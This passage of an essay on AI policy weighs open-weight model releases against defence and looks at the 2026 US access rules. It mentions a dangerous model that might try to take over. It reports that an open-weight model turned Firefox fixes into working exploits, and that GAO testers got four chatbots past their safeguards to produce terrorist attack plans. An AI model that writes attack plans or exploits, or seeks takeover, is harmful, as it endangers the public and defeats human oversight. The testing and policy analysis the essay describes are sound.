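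Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if AI companies' own models are trustworthy, a lead of about six months gives the companies time to warn people about a dangerous open-weight model that might try to take over, and to prepare for it. The essay finds human misuse more troubling. The lead can also help against misuse, but how much depends on how quickly people can build the defence.

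A few months can be enough to find and repair many software flaws, which is why about 40 companies received Claude Mythos Preview before anyone else. But repairs protect users only once they are installed. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that led Barry's comparison, could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks before users received them. Firefox publishes its code, so an attacker can read a fix, work out which flaw it repairs and attack users who still have the old version. This worked for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defenders may therefore gain more from installing repairs sooner after they are written than from a longer lead over open-weight models.

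Four months is far too short for most biological defences. The first Covid-19 vaccines took a record eleven months or so from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to emergency approval, and RAND expects the hardest of its proposed defences to take more than four years. But four months is just long enough to run an eight-week laboratory trial to test whether a new model helps beginners. If it does, governments would know a little before everyone else had an equivalent model, and could at least tighten the checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

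### Strengthening defences instead

Some critics of restriction would put most of the effort into defence. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version of this approach "d/acc", for defensive (also decentralised or democratic) acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect everyone without anyone having to decide who is trustworthy, such as systems that clean indoor air or detect outbreaks early, and software whose security a computer can prove. He argues that when defence is easier than attack, a society can stay safe without giving anyone great power over the rest.

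In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and argue that policy should make society more resilient. They think restrictions on AI's spread are very hard to enforce and leave everyone dependent on a few suppliers, so a single failure can do more damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A criminal who wants a fraudulent email can ask for an ordinary marketing message and add the malicious link afterwards. The request contains no sign of fraud, but the recipient's email filter might detect the link. They would therefore put most protection at the point of attack. This is persuasive for email fraud, which filters have fought for decades, but less so for an engineered disease, where the defence would have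 to protect people's bodies from infection.

How far defence can replace restriction depends on the weapon:

- **Hacking** suits it best, provided that repairs reach the clinics and water companies that are slow to install them.
- **Airborne disease** suits it in principle. Filters and ultraviolet lamps work against natural and engineered germs alike, so they would be worth having even if no attack ever came. But fitting them in enough buildings would take years.
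- **Drones and missiles** suit it poorly. A government can protect a minister or a power station, but not every street.
- **Nuclear weapons** hardly suit it at all. Controlling uranium and plutonium has worked much better than any plan to protect a city from a bomb.

Defence and restriction can also work together, and Buterin himself came to accept restriction in an emergency. In January 2025 he suggested that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if milder measures, such as legal liability, proved too weak. Large AI chips would run only if three international bodies approved them every week. The bodies would have to approve all the chips or none, so a government could not disable its rivals' computers and keep its own running. The design would gain time without creating a privileged group, but it requires agreement between governments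 that distrust each other.

### The access rules of 2026

Companies began restricting access before governments did. Under "trusted access", a company offers a model's riskiest capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic does this with Mythos, and OpenAI started a scheme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026.

According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, an American executive order signed on 2 June told agencies to adopt, by 1 August, a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. It also told them to develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". According to an analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the government can see a model up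 to 30 days before its release, and the order states that no licence is required.

Ten days later the government restricted access without one. The Commerce Department used its power over exports to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Anthropic had to withdraw both models and could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported.

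Congress considered a more formal system in August. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes a bill whose full licensing rules would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. According to an early reading, the bill would not end open-source AI, but the regulator could change the thresholds. Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the whole text, noted that the bill did not require companies to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. A licensing law can therefore give a regulator a lot of future power without guaranteeing much safety.

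These tiers restore a division like the old one between states and everyone else, but now it is between approved and unapproved users. A bank in New York may have a capability that most governments lack. In June the division was by nationality, so a British hospital was excluded just as a terrorist would be.

Whether the restrictions are legitimate depends on who decides and who can check the decision. Published criteria, a right of appeal and outside inspection would let people see whether officials were blocking a dangerous model or punishing a company they disliked. In June the government was already in dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Because the test is classified, outsiders cannot find out whether that dispute influenced the export directive. Advocates of restriction want those who hold the technology to be accountable. The American system of 2026 made the companies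 more accountable to the government, but it did not give the public more oversight of the government.

### Leaks in the fence

Restricting access to a model also does little good if approved or public users can get it to help with an attack. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports a test in which investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government, got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid. All four were closed models with safeguards that failed to prevent this. The plans wouldn't necessarily make an attacker more capable, since much of their content may be available elsewhere.

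Juelich also co-wrote the Belfer Center's October 2026 pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism with Stephen Casper and others. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. In Pazzanese's 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper defined a major attack as one that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does at least $1 billion of damage. Some laws on advanced AI use the same thresholds.

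The prediction most relevant to restricting access is that the attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards. This is broad, but it excludes well-protected closed models. If Casper is right, banning open-weight models would block only one of the two likely routes, as would safeguarding closed models while releasing equally capable open-weight ones. The definition of the attack also covers much more than the mass harm that once required a state. A chemical attack that seriously injured 60 people would qualify if AI had helped enough, so the prediction could come true without anyone becoming superempowered.

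Even an attack of that size could change the rules quickly. Breaking Defense (2026) expects it could bring direct regulation of safety filters, compulsory data collection and surveillance, export controls and limits on distributing models. The article warns that such rules would help China and urges AI companies to prepare for conventional terrorism as seriously as for biological and chemical weapons. People who fear government power more than terrorists have a similar reason to want modest safeguards early. President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the American government's surveillance powers, 45 days after September 11.
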